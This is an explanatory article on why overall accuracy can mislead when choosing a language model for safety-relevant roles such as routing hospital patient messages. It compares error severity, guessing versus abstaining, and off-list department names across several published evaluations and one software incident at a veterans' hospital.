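# Choosing a language model for a safety-relevant role when overall accuracy and specific errors favour different models

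## What does it mean for accuracy and error types to favour different models?

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Companies and public bodies build these models into systems that answer customers, summarise documents or sort incoming post. Usually several models could do the same job, and organisations commonly choose between them by giving them all the same test cases and taking the one with the most correct answers.

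Comparing models by overall accuracy works well when one mistake is about as bad as another. In some jobs, though, some mistakes are much worse than others, and the model with the fewest mistakes overall can make more of the dangerous ones. Ranking the models by accuracy then favours a different model than ranking them by dangerous mistakes.

Four terms help to describe the problem:

- A model's *role* is the job it does in a system, together with its users, its inputs and the actions that follow from its output. Sorting messages for a clerk who reads every one is a different role from sorting them straight into departments' inboxes.
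- *Overall accuracy* is the share of all test cases that the model answers correctly, with every error counted the same.
- An *error category* is a group of errors of one kind, such as naming a department that does not exist.
- *Severity* is how much harm an error would do if nobody caught it.

### A model that directs hospital messages

One safety-relevant role for a model is reading patients' messages and sending each one to a clinical department. Hospitals already use models for similar work. In 2024 a large Dutch academic hospital used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, to sort patients' messages into four categories before a second model drafted replies, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an even more similar task in *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*. They gave 14 models descriptions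 of patients with rare diseases and a list of 30 specialties, and asked where each patient should go first. A wrong first choice can lead to several transfers and a late diagnosis.

A confusion table records how such a model answered every test case. Each row is a true answer and each column is an answer the model gave. The invented example below uses 100 messages and a hospital with three departments.

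| True department | Sent to cardiology | Sent to chest medicine | Sent to eye clinic | Sent to a name not in the directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology (40) | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chest medicine (40) | 5 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Eye clinic (20) | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and add up to 90, so overall accuracy is 90%. Nine of the ten mistakes are swaps between cardiology and chest medicine, which see many of the same patients and forward each other's messages. If the model instead addressed those nine messages to a "Heart and Lung Unit" that the hospital does not have, they would move to the last column and nobody would open them. Accuracy would still be 90%, because the calculation uses only the diagonal and the total. A manager who receives only the percentage cannot work out the table from it.

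The main example is also constructed: no hospital ran this test. Suppose a hospital tries two models, A and B, on 1,000 messages that must reach the right department. An error is *minor* if the message lands in a neighbouring department, which forwards it. An error is *serious* if it leaves the message with no department able to act on it. Sometimes the cause is an *off-list name*, a department name that does not appear in the hospital's directory. Sometimes it is a *wrong valid department*, one that exists but is the wrong one for the patient. (The chest clinic will forward a heart patient's message, so that error stays minor. The team that orders spectacles may not.)

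| Result on 1,000 messages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right department | 930 | 900 |
| Minor errors | 40 | 92 |
| Serious errors | 30 | 8 |
| Serious errors that are off-list names | 24 | 2 |
| Serious errors that are wrong valid departments | 6 | 6 |
| Overall accuracy | 93.0% | 90.0% |

Model A is three percentage points more accurate, but Model B makes 22 fewer serious errors. That difference comes entirely from off-list names; the models make the same number of serious errors involving real departments. The choice depends on how B's 52 extra minor errors weigh against A's 22 extra serious ones, and on whether a simple check against the directory could stop the off-list names.

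For patients, the models should be compared on serious errors per thousand messages, which is 30 for A and 8 for B. The share of errors that are serious, 43% of A's 70 and 8% of B's 100, describes a typical mistake, and it can mislead because a model that makes many harmless errors will have a low share. This happened in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which tested how well models identify organisms from pictures and measured severity as the number of ranks of biological classification between a wrong answer and the truth. Llama-3.2-Vision got the phylum, one of the broadest groups, wrong 45% of the time, yet its average severity there was only 0.16 because most of its errors were near misses.

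### Errors have unequal consequences

Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, whatever its consequences. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for a lift, which could do a great deal. Medical researchers met the same problem before language models became common. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) lists ways that scores mislead people who test image-reading software, gathered through repeated surveys of 62 experts. For example, when software grades how advanced a disease is, giving a low grade to a severely ill patient should be penalised heavily, but the common classification scores treat it like any other error.

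If serious errors were always a fixed fraction of all errors, none of this would affect the choice of model, because fewer errors would mean fewer serious ones too. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tested that assumption on 21 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions, and other language models graded every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident invention), with human raters checking a sample. Wang then borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes:

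log₁₀ N = a − b·m

Here N is the number of errors of severity m or worse, and b measures how quickly N falls as m rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave faulty answers to 58.6% of the questions, but b was about 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B. With each additional point of severity, N falls about 4.5-fold for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13-fold for Ministral-14B.

The exact slopes are somewhat suspect. When Wang merged the nine-step severity scale into five levels, the ranking of models by b did not hold, and several other checks he had fixed in advance also failed. A simpler comparison, counting the errors graded 3 or higher, still separated 58 pairs of models with nearly equal error rates.

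His raters also sorted the errors by cause, and the causes differed by severity. Among the mildest errors, 71% were failures to retrieve a fact correctly and none were fabrications. Among errors of severity 2 or higher, 39% were fabrications. A model can therefore become more accurate by recalling facts better without making many fewer of the most harmful errors. Model A, a hypothetical example, recalls the hospital's departments more accurately than B does, but a larger share of its errors are made-up departments.

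### Test cases are not mixed as real cases are

Overall accuracy is an average over the cases in a test, and the mix of those cases seldom matches the mix a model will receive in use. In the rare-disease test by Song and colleagues, 330 of the 629 cases came from a single dataset, so that dataset carried more than half the weight in each model's overall score.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short patient cases and asked six models whether each patient needed the emergency department, an ordinary appointment or observation at home. Half of the cases were emergencies, so, as the researchers point out, sending every patient to the emergency department would score 50% and miss no emergencies. In a clinic where one patient in ten is an emergency, the same rule would score 10%.

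The mix of messages can also change which model is more accurate. Suppose that 800 of the hospital's 1,000 test messages describe a single complaint and 200 describe several. A gets 98% of the single-complaint messages right and 73% of the multiple-complaint ones, while B gets 91% and 86%. Those rates produce the 930 and 900 correct answers in the table. If a share *h* of real messages describe several complaints, A's accuracy is 98 − 25*h* per cent and B's is 91 − 5*h* per cent. B is therefore more accurate when *h* is above 0.35, as at a hospital where four messages in ten describe several complaints. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes the general argument that a test whose spread of difficulty differs from that of the intended use can distort the gap between two models and, in severe cases, reverse their order.

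*AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the urgency of medical problems, using cases from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time changed individual scores by up to 13.5 percentage points and a model's rank by as many as five places, although the overall ranking stayed broadly the same.

When the mix of cases changes, the rate of one kind of error can change much more than the average error rate. In *Answer or Defer?* (2026), models looked at brain scans and answered yes or no. When Gemma-4-12B, a Google model, answered yes, it was wrong 17% of the time on the original scans, 70% of which were positive. Recalculated for a mix with 10% positive scans, the figure was 81%. The calculation left the model's ability to tell positive from negative scans unchanged, and the figure rose because there were far more negative scans on which a yes could be wrong. Counts of serious errors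 need the same caution, because a model that makes 30 serious errors in 1,000 test messages will make 30 in 1,000 real ones only if the messages that provoke them are equally common in both.

### Models differ in how readily they guess

An uncertain model can guess, abstain by declining to answer or responding "I don't know", or hedge with a safe, general answer. Most tests count an abstention as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help the score.

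Kalai and colleagues measured the effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and two older OpenAI models.

| Share of questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Not answered | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many false answers. The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. o4-mini's original lead came from its willingness to guess and disappeared once both models guessed.

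A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to reverse the ranking by accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8*L* per hundred questions and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8*L*, so GPT-5-mini is ahead when *L* exceeds about 0.08. Under the same scoring, guessing raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold rises from zero with no penalty to 90% with a penalty of 9.

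Hedging changes the direction of the errors. Kimi 3.0 and Ant Afu, two of the six models that Cai and colleagues tested, each made 17 triage errors in 150 responses (88.67% accuracy). Kimi rated the case as less urgent than it was (under-triage) 9 times and as more urgent (over-triage) 8 times. Ant Afu under-triaged 4 times and over-triaged 13 times. A hospital worried about missed emergencies might prefer Ant Afu's errors, while one with a crowded emergency department might prefer Kimi's. The numbers are small, and cautious triage did not make the rest of the advice much safer. Two urologists found dangerous errors in 5 of Ant Afu's responses and 6 of Kimi's.

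Model B's results could come from such a habit. If it sends every unclear message to general medicine, it will make very few serious errors but many minor ones, which will lower its accuracy.

### The same models in another role

Suppose A and B instead draft the hospital's monthly newsletter, and an editor reads each draft before it goes out. If the model writes "Heart Care Centre" instead of "cardiology", the editor corrects it or, at worst, a reader is briefly puzzled. No patient is waiting for an answer. Naming an invented department is now about as bad as naming a neighbouring one, and the editor notices how many corrections each model needs. If the error rates carried over from the routing test, A would need 70 corrections and B would need 100 per thousand mentions of a department.

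The routing figures might not carry over to a newsletter, where other qualities count for more. In the urology study, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest triage accuracy of the six models, 80.67%, but the highest score for ordering information sensibly and making it easy to act on, 4.86 out of 5. (With only 50 patient cases, none of the differences in accuracy between pairs of models was statistically significant.) Rankings on general leaderboards also depend on what the user wants. *BenchScope* (2026) took a ranking built from six tests and tried 10,000 random ways of weighting them. A different model came first in 38% of the trials, and 23 models came first at least once. The editor can't tell from the routing figures whether A or B writes the better newsletter, so she would need to run her own test.

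## How often do the two rankings disagree?

No one has counted, across many kinds of work, how often the most accurate model also makes more of the worst errors. Researchers have scored the same models both ways in only a few tests, and the results differ. On one large test of knowledge, the most accurate model gives at least three times as many false answers as a rival. In a study of advice on breathing problems, one model was the most accurate and also made the fewest errors of every kind. Whether the rankings disagree depends a lot on how far apart the models are in accuracy and how readily each one guesses.

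### False answers in a test of knowledge

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models answer from memory, without search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades the outputs of others, then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers in those four groups, then:

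accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered incorrectly, out of those it did not get right, so it describes what the model does when it lacks the right answer. Multiplying this rate by the percentage of questions the model did not get right gives the number of false answers a user would see per hundred questions. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many incorrect answers as correct ones gets 0.

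When the test came out, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared first place on accuracy with 39%. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so they gave false answers to about 39% and 49% of all the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but gave false answers to about 31% and had the highest net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero.

The leaders have changed several times since then. A different model led each of the three rankings in an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*, and again in the company's results later in 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The last row of the table comes from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision from which the company removed questions that had become too easy. Its scores are not comparable with those in the rows above.

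| Results page | Most accurate | Highest net score | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in 2026 | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) | Grok 4.20 |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | GPT-6 Astra (44) | MiniCPM5-1B (1%) |
| Early December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) | Gemini 4 Carbon (4%) |

The most accurate model never had the lowest hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply about 12 false answers per hundred questions (79% accuracy minus a net score of 67), which is more than half of the 21 it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gives at most about 4 false answers per hundred, but it also gets fewer right. Its net score is at most 64, the third-best on the list, so its accuracy is at most about 66%. A developer who chose it over Claude Fable 5.2 would lose at least 13 correct answers per hundred questions and avoid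 roughly 8 to 11 false ones.

A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had the third-lowest rate in December, at 8%. It gave false answers to 8% of the questions it failed to get right, so it must have declined or only partly answered the other 92%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch. A hospital that chose a message router by hallucination rate alone might get one that hands most messages back to a clerk.

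AA-Omniscience shows that accuracy is a poor guide to how often a model gives a false answer when it could have abstained. It can't show whether those answers are serious, because its formulas, like overall accuracy, weight all false answers equally.

### Severity among models with similar error rates

Wang's ERRORQUAKE test, published in June 2026, does grade severity. It covers 21 open-weight models, which form 210 pairs. Wang looked for pairs with error rates less than five percentage points apart but clearly different slopes *b*, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals (the ranges that allow for chance) did not overlap. He found 85 such pairs using scores based on human ratings and 31 using judge models alone. Other ways of combining the judges' grades gave between 7 and 58. Depending on the grading, between 3% and 40% of all pairs had similar error rates but different severity profiles.

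A different slope does not always mean more serious errors, and Wang's main example shows why. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B have equal error rates, and DeepSeek-V3.2's flatter slope suggests that more of its errors are grave. Wang also published the number of errors at or above each level of severity, scaled up to a million questions from a run of about 4,000:

| Severity | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
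|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or higher | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2.0 or higher | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 or higher | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3.0 or higher | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or higher | 501 | 752 |

In the original run, each model gave 17 answers at severity 3 on Wang's scale, which covers answers built around a wrong central claim. DeepSeek-V3.2 makes fewer errors at lower severity levels. A developer comparing these two would have no reason to avoid DeepSeek-V3.2, despite its slope.

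The slopes are misleading because Wang's method uses a different starting point for each model. DeepSeek-V3.2's slope includes errors of severity 0.5 or higher, while Ministral-14B's includes only those of 2.5 or higher. If both slopes start at 2.5, Wang's formula gives about 0.93 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.12 for Ministral-14B, but only 44 and 73 answers fall in that range, so the gap could easily be chance. If both start at 0.5, the order reverses because Ministral-14B's slope drops to 0.53.

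The same counts contain better examples of disagreement. Mistral-Medium-3 was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-Next-80B, with an error rate of 58.9% against 59.2%, but it made more than twice as many major errors, meaning those of severity 3 or higher (7,574 per million questions against 3,252). Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, had a much lower error rate of 38.7% but made about 19 times as many major errors as Qwen3-Next-80B. That comparison is less reliable, because the second judge model often failed to return a grade for small models, and in the full run of 10,000 questions Gemma-3-4B's error rate was 55.8%, not far below Qwen3-Next-80B's 61.2%.

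ERRORQUAKE's results are suggestive, because they come from one independent researcher and the judge models graded too harshly. In a pilot with 100 answers, the judges caught every error that a human rater placed at severity 3 or higher, but the human agreed with only 22% of the ratings the judges gave in that range. The true numbers of major errors are probably several times smaller than the published ones. The judges were also harsher on some models than on others, which could distort comparisons between those models.

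In one of the failed checks, Wang tried to predict each model's major errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. His predictions came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only 4 of the 21 models and were too low for the other 17. A developer who hopes to save on testing therefore can't safely estimate the rate of serious errors from the minor ones and has to count the serious errors directly.

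Wang also reports that larger models have flatter slopes, which would mean that a bigger share of their worse errors are very bad. This held among the 14 "dense" models, which use all of their parameters for every word, when each model's slope had its own starting point (a correlation of −0.56). With a fixed starting point, the correlation was positive (+0.84 at 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5). Wang attributes the flatter slopes to large models making fewer small slips, which leaves fabrications as a larger share of their errors. Even if he is right, this would not mean that large models make serious errors more often. The highest rates of major errors, more than 50,000 per million questions, belonged to Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, two of the smallest models he tested.

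### Unstable answers and misleading reasons

A model that answers correctly can still be hard to rely on, because it may change its answer when someone rewords the question or cite reasons that had no influence on the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) looked for both problems in six models in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, using 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

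To measure stability, the researchers gave each model three rewordings of every question and recorded how often the answer stayed the same. To test the models' reasons, they had each model name five clinical concepts that supported its answer, then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as having mattered only if deleting it changed the answer. In one case, a model cited a newborn's heart defect and unusual facial features. Deleting the heart defect changed the answer, but deleting the facial features did not.

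| Model | Accuracy | Same answer after rewording | Cited concepts that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 87% | 90% | 23% |
| MiniMax | 83% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 86% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 84% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 70% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 55% | 49% | 28% |

The models rank in the same order on accuracy and stability, apart from one tie. But accuracy did not predict whether the stated reasons mattered. MiniMax came second on accuracy and last on how often its reasons mattered, and the concepts behind correct answers mattered less often (21%) than those behind incorrect ones (40%).

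That last result may be less serious than it sounds. When a patient has four clear signs of a disease, a good doctor would reach the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing, and this test would record each sign as irrelevant. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can leave other clues in place, so their score may understate how much a model used a concept. The result matters to the choice of model mainly when someone acts on the explanation. A misleading reason can do harm if a nurse reads it before approving an urgent referral, but nobody sees the reasons if the model only puts a department's name on a message.

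### Differences between departments

Overall scores can also agree when scores for individual dangers do not. For *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, a separate team, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), wrote 2,069 open-ended questions covering 26 clinical departments. Thirty-two specialist physicians revised the questions and set the marking criteria. Seventeen of the 30 criteria concern safety, such as whether a model notices a severe allergy. The other 13 concern effectiveness, such as whether it diagnoses common diseases. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5, and most of those covering dangers that could kill a patient have a weight of 5.

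Six models took the test in May and June 2025, averaging 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures. A simple average of the published scores puts MedGPT first on both, followed by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, then Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-235B, which were almost level, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet last.

The disagreements appear in the results for individual departments, patient groups and criteria. Wang and colleagues report that no model came first in every department or for every group of patients. DeepSeek-R1 was relatively weak on safety in obstetrics and psychiatry but competitive in thyroid and breast surgery. It scored higher than o3 for avoiding errors in calculating doses (0.76 against 0.51, out of 1), but o3 scored higher for avoiding wrong advice on who should not have a vaccine (0.96 against 0.80). A vaccination clinic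 could therefore reasonably choose o3, while a children's ward more concerned with dose calculation could choose DeepSeek-R1.

MedGPT's first place calls for some caution because its maker, Medlinker, employs nine of the paper's authors, including the first. MedGPT led the next model by 15.3% overall and 19.8% on safety, so the result could be genuine, but the people who designed the test had an interest in it. Another weakness is that the judge model, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the six models tested, so it graded its own answers. Its agreement with cancer specialists was 0.601, on a measure where guessing would score 0.5, while the specialists' agreement with one another was 0.625. Claude-3.7-Sonnet's results are also strangely low, at 0.10 for diagnosing common diseases, possibly because of a fault in the set-up. The variation between departments is easier to believe than the ranking,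 since Medlinker had nothing to gain from finding that its model did not win everywhere.

### A study in which one model was best throughout

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found no conflict between accuracy and safety. In July 2026, the researchers put 150 patients' questions about breathing problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. The questions were split equally between low, moderate and high risk, and the right advice for the high-risk ones was to get emergency care at once. Each model answered every question twice, in separate conversations several days apart.

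Two respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them, and a third settled the important disagreements. They scored accuracy and safety separately and compared the recommended urgency with a standard a clinician panel had set beforehand. An answer was "clinically acceptable" if it was accurate, recognised the essential warning signs, contained no major error and did not recommend care that was too slow.

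| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate and complete | 64.7% | 56.0% | 47.3% |
| Clinically acceptable | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Correct or acceptable urgency | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Under-triage | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Over-triage | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| High-risk questions: correct or acceptable urgency | 84.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
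| High-risk questions: under-triage | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent advice in both rounds | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The three models rank in the same order in every row, at each level of risk, and in each of the seven groups of questions, such as asthma and chronic cough. A hospital could have picked the safest model by looking at accuracy alone.

Part of this agreement comes from the definitions, since an answer with a major safety error could not count as acceptable. But the physicians scored accuracy separately from safety, and ranking the models by their share of fully accurate answers gives the same order. The triage figures are more informative. In the urology test described earlier, two models were equally accurate, and the one with less under-triage had more over-triage. Here, ChatGPT-5.5 had the least under-triage and also slightly the least over-triage, so its advantage came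 at least partly from judging urgency better.

The three models' differences on rarer errors are small enough that they could be due to chance. Severe under-triage, such as advising a routine appointment in an emergency, occurred in 2, 5 and 8 answers, over-triage in 8, 10 and 11, and major safety errors on high-risk questions in 4, 7 and 11. Xiao and colleagues tested pairs of models only on acceptability, where all three differences were statistically significant. Even the best model, ChatGPT-5.5, recommended care that was too slow for 4 of the 50 high-risk questions, and the researchers advise against letting any of the three decide on emergency triage independently.

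### When accuracy is an adequate guide

The number of serious errors a model makes is its total number of errors multiplied by the share that are serious. The more accurate model therefore makes more serious errors than the less accurate one when a larger share of its errors are serious and its lead in accuracy is too small to offset the difference.

In the respiratory study, Grok 4.1 gave 39 unacceptable answers and ChatGPT-5.5 gave 18. With 2.2 times fewer unacceptable answers, ChatGPT-5.5 would have made more major safety errors only if they had been over 2.2 times as common among those answers as they were among Grok 4.1's. They were less common, at 28% against 38%, so both rankings favoured ChatGPT-5.5. Mistral-Medium-3 gave only slightly fewer unacceptable answers than Qwen3-Next-80B, but the share that were major safety errors was 2.3 times as high, so it made more major safety errors.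 The rankings also disagree for the two hospital routers. B makes 1.4 times as many errors as A, but A's errors are serious 5.4 times as often, so A makes a larger number of serious errors.

As a rough rule, these comparisons suggest that a lead of a few percentage points in accuracy is weak evidence that a model is safer, since two evenly matched models in Wang's data differed twofold in their share of major errors. If one model makes a third as many errors as the other, it will usually be the safer one, although a large difference in severity could still reverse the order. It is certain to be safer only if it makes fewer errors in total than the other makes serious errors.

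The rule also assumes that the models abstain about equally often. Claude Fable 5.2 gives the right answer more often than Gemini 4 Carbon, but most of its failures are false answers, while nearly all of Gemini 4 Carbon's are abstentions or partial answers. If a model can abstain, a developer should count false answers and abstentions separately before comparing accuracy.

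## What goes wrong when a model names a clinical department?

Each of Model A's 30 serious errors left a patient's message with nobody able to act on it. The messages went astray in different ways, though, and staff would discover some of the errors much sooner than others. Suppose a patient writes that her right hand went numb yesterday and that she keeps dropping things. Her message belongs with the stroke clinic, which is part of the neurology department. A model can misdirect it in four ways:

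| Error | Model's answer | What happens to the message | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | "Hand Sensation Unit" | It matches no inbox and stays undelivered | Nobody, unless the software raises an alert or the patient writes again |
| Name from another hospital | "Neurosciences Centre" | It matches no inbox here, though it would elsewhere | A clerk, if one saw it, would know where to send it |
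| Wrong valid department | Hand surgery | It arrives, and she may get a routine appointment for a trapped nerve | Perhaps the surgeon, weeks later |
| Right department, wrong sub-specialty | Neurology, epilepsy clinic | It arrives, and the clinic passes it to colleagues | Probably the first nurse who reads it |

The "Hand Sensation Unit" and the "Neurosciences Centre" are not in the hospital's directory, so a computer could catch them by looking them up. Hand surgery and the epilepsy clinic would pass the same check because both exist.

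### Messages that reach nobody

In one well-documented case, which did not involve a language model, medical orders went where nobody looked. In October 2020 the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center, a hospital for military veterans in Spokane, Washington, began using new records software from Oracle Cerner. If a doctor ordered a scan or a referral that matched no destination in the software's menu, the software sent the order to a folder called the "unknown queue", according to *Roughly 150 Patients Harmed by Flaw in the New VA Medical Records* (2022). Staff did not know about the folder, and the software did not alert doctors that their orders had not arrived. By June 2021 more than 11,000 orders had gone there.

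VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes harm to patients. The news site MeriTalk reported that the department's reviewers identified 149 adverse events, of which 2 were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. Fierce Healthcare's *Patient safety issues with VA Cerner EHR caused harm to veterans* describes one of the major cases. A clinician ordered psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but the order went to the unknown queue and nobody booked the appointment. The patient later rang a crisis line with a razor in his hand and was hospitalised. According to VA OIG, the department's health service rated the fault "very difficult to detect".

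An off-list name from a language model would have the same effect wherever delivery software silently sets aside unrecognised names. Published accuracy figures don't always count such names as errors, because researchers sometimes remove unusable answers before scoring. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of 39,375 patients from a university hospital's emergency department in Thessaloniki, Greece. Each model chose one of 15 destinations for each patient, and the researchers compared its choice with the physician's. They excluded answers that named a non-existent clinic, broke the required format or matched none of the hospital's categories. The last column below counts those answers as errors.

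| Model | Accuracy on usable answers | Unusable answers | Accuracy on all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.1% | 3.8% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 66.8% | 9.6% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 64.5% | 2.5% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.0 | 63.8% | 7.1% | 59.3% |

DeepSeek drops from a close second to third. When Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all gave usable answers for a patient, their answers matched the physicians' almost equally often, so the models differ mainly in how many answers a hospital could not have used. DeepSeek would have produced about nine unusable answers a day in Thessaloniki.

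GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode had the fewest unusable answers of the seven models, at 2.1%, but it chose poorly among the real destinations. Its agreement with the physicians was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The figures for unusable answers include formatting faults, so they are upper limits on the number of off-list names. The researchers also asked for clinic names in Greek capital letters, so some excluded answers may be correct but translated differently.

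### Names that exist at another hospital

Models learn department names from text about many hospitals, but hospitals divide medicine differently, so a name that is correct at one may not exist at another. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had two physicians label the same 860 patient records twice, once for a large Chinese hospital with 45 departments and once for a smaller one with 25. The large hospital has clinics for neurology and for nephrology (kidney disease). The smaller one has neither, but has a general internal medicine clinic. The smaller hospital also has an "Orthopedic Clinic", while the large one splits that work among clinics for joints, spines and injuries.

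The models in this test questioned a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o, and had to give a department's name exactly as it appeared on the list. After five rounds, GPT-5 chose the correct department for 73.1% of patients at the large hospital and 81.6% at the smaller one. The large hospital's longer list requires finer distinctions, which probably accounts for much of the gap, but the accuracy figures do not separate off-list names from other errors.

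The best model also depended on how much the patient had said. At the large hospital, Qwen3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 when given only the patient's opening description (67.2% against 65.8%), but after five rounds of conversation GPT-5 led by 73.1% to 67.2%. A model that sorts written messages usually gets only the opening description, so a developer who relied on scores from conversations could choose the wrong model for that job.

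Sometimes the error comes from the list of departments the model is given. Nedos and colleagues offered their models "Orthopedics" as a destination, although the Thessaloniki hospital has no dedicated orthopaedics department and treats only a few urgent orthopaedic cases. A model that sent a patient with a broken wrist there would have been following its instructions. The English version of those instructions also includes "Pathology" where the results refer to "Internal Medicine". The Greek word for internal medicine is *pathologia*, but the pathology department in an English-speaking hospital examines tissue samples and would have no use for a patient's message.

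### Real departments that are wrong for the patient

A message sent to a real but wrong department still reaches someone, and what happens next depends on whether that person recognises the mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Triage and Guidance in Emergency Departments Using Large Language Models*, studied these errors with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They wrote 264 patient descriptions from published case reports, covering 33 departments common in Chinese hospitals, and gave each one to the model three times. Two physicians judged every recommendation, and a third settled disagreements.

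GPT-4o's recommendations were right 92.6% of the time. Its accuracy was 100% for ophthalmology, 97.5% for neurology, 85% for orthopaedics and 80% for dermatology. Eye diseases overlap little with other departments' work, whereas a dermatologist needs to see a rash and the model had only a description of it. (The figures for single departments need some caution. The researchers published them for nine departments with at least 30 descriptions each, which would require 270 descriptions, more than the whole test contained.)

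The physicians attributed 43% of the errors to the model relying too heavily on medical history. One patient previously diagnosed with cancer at the top of the stomach came in with drowsiness and hallucinations before sleep, and GPT-4o recommended gastrointestinal surgery. Errors like this will mostly affect people with long medical histories, so a hospital that tests its models on short messages from otherwise healthy people could miss them.

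In Thessaloniki, the models had the most trouble with destinations that depend on urgency. Nedos and colleagues scored each destination with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model sends a department most of the patients who belong there and few who don't. Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model, scored 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.85 for paediatrics, but only 0.24 for the fast track, which takes minor cases, and 0.19 for the shock room, where staff treat patients in immediate danger. It sent many patients from both groups to internal medicine. Some records lacked vital signs such as blood pressure, which may explain part of the failure. A patient who needs resuscitation could die while waiting in internal medicine, whereas a fast-track patient would lose only some time.

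A model can have high overall accuracy and still do poorly in small departments. In a separate part of their study, Liu and colleagues gave models 612 finished conversations from 35 departments. They calculated accuracy and macro-F1, the average of the departments' F1 scores, which gives a tiny clinic the same weight as a busy one. GPT-4o was more accurate than the small model Gemma 9B (74.1% to 69.0%), but their macro-F1 scores were almost equal (44.4% and 44.7%), so GPT-4o's advantage came mostly from the busy departments. OpenAI's o1 did better than both on each measure, with 77.9% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 56.7%. Some small departments had only a few cases, so a handful of answers can change macro-F1 noticeably.

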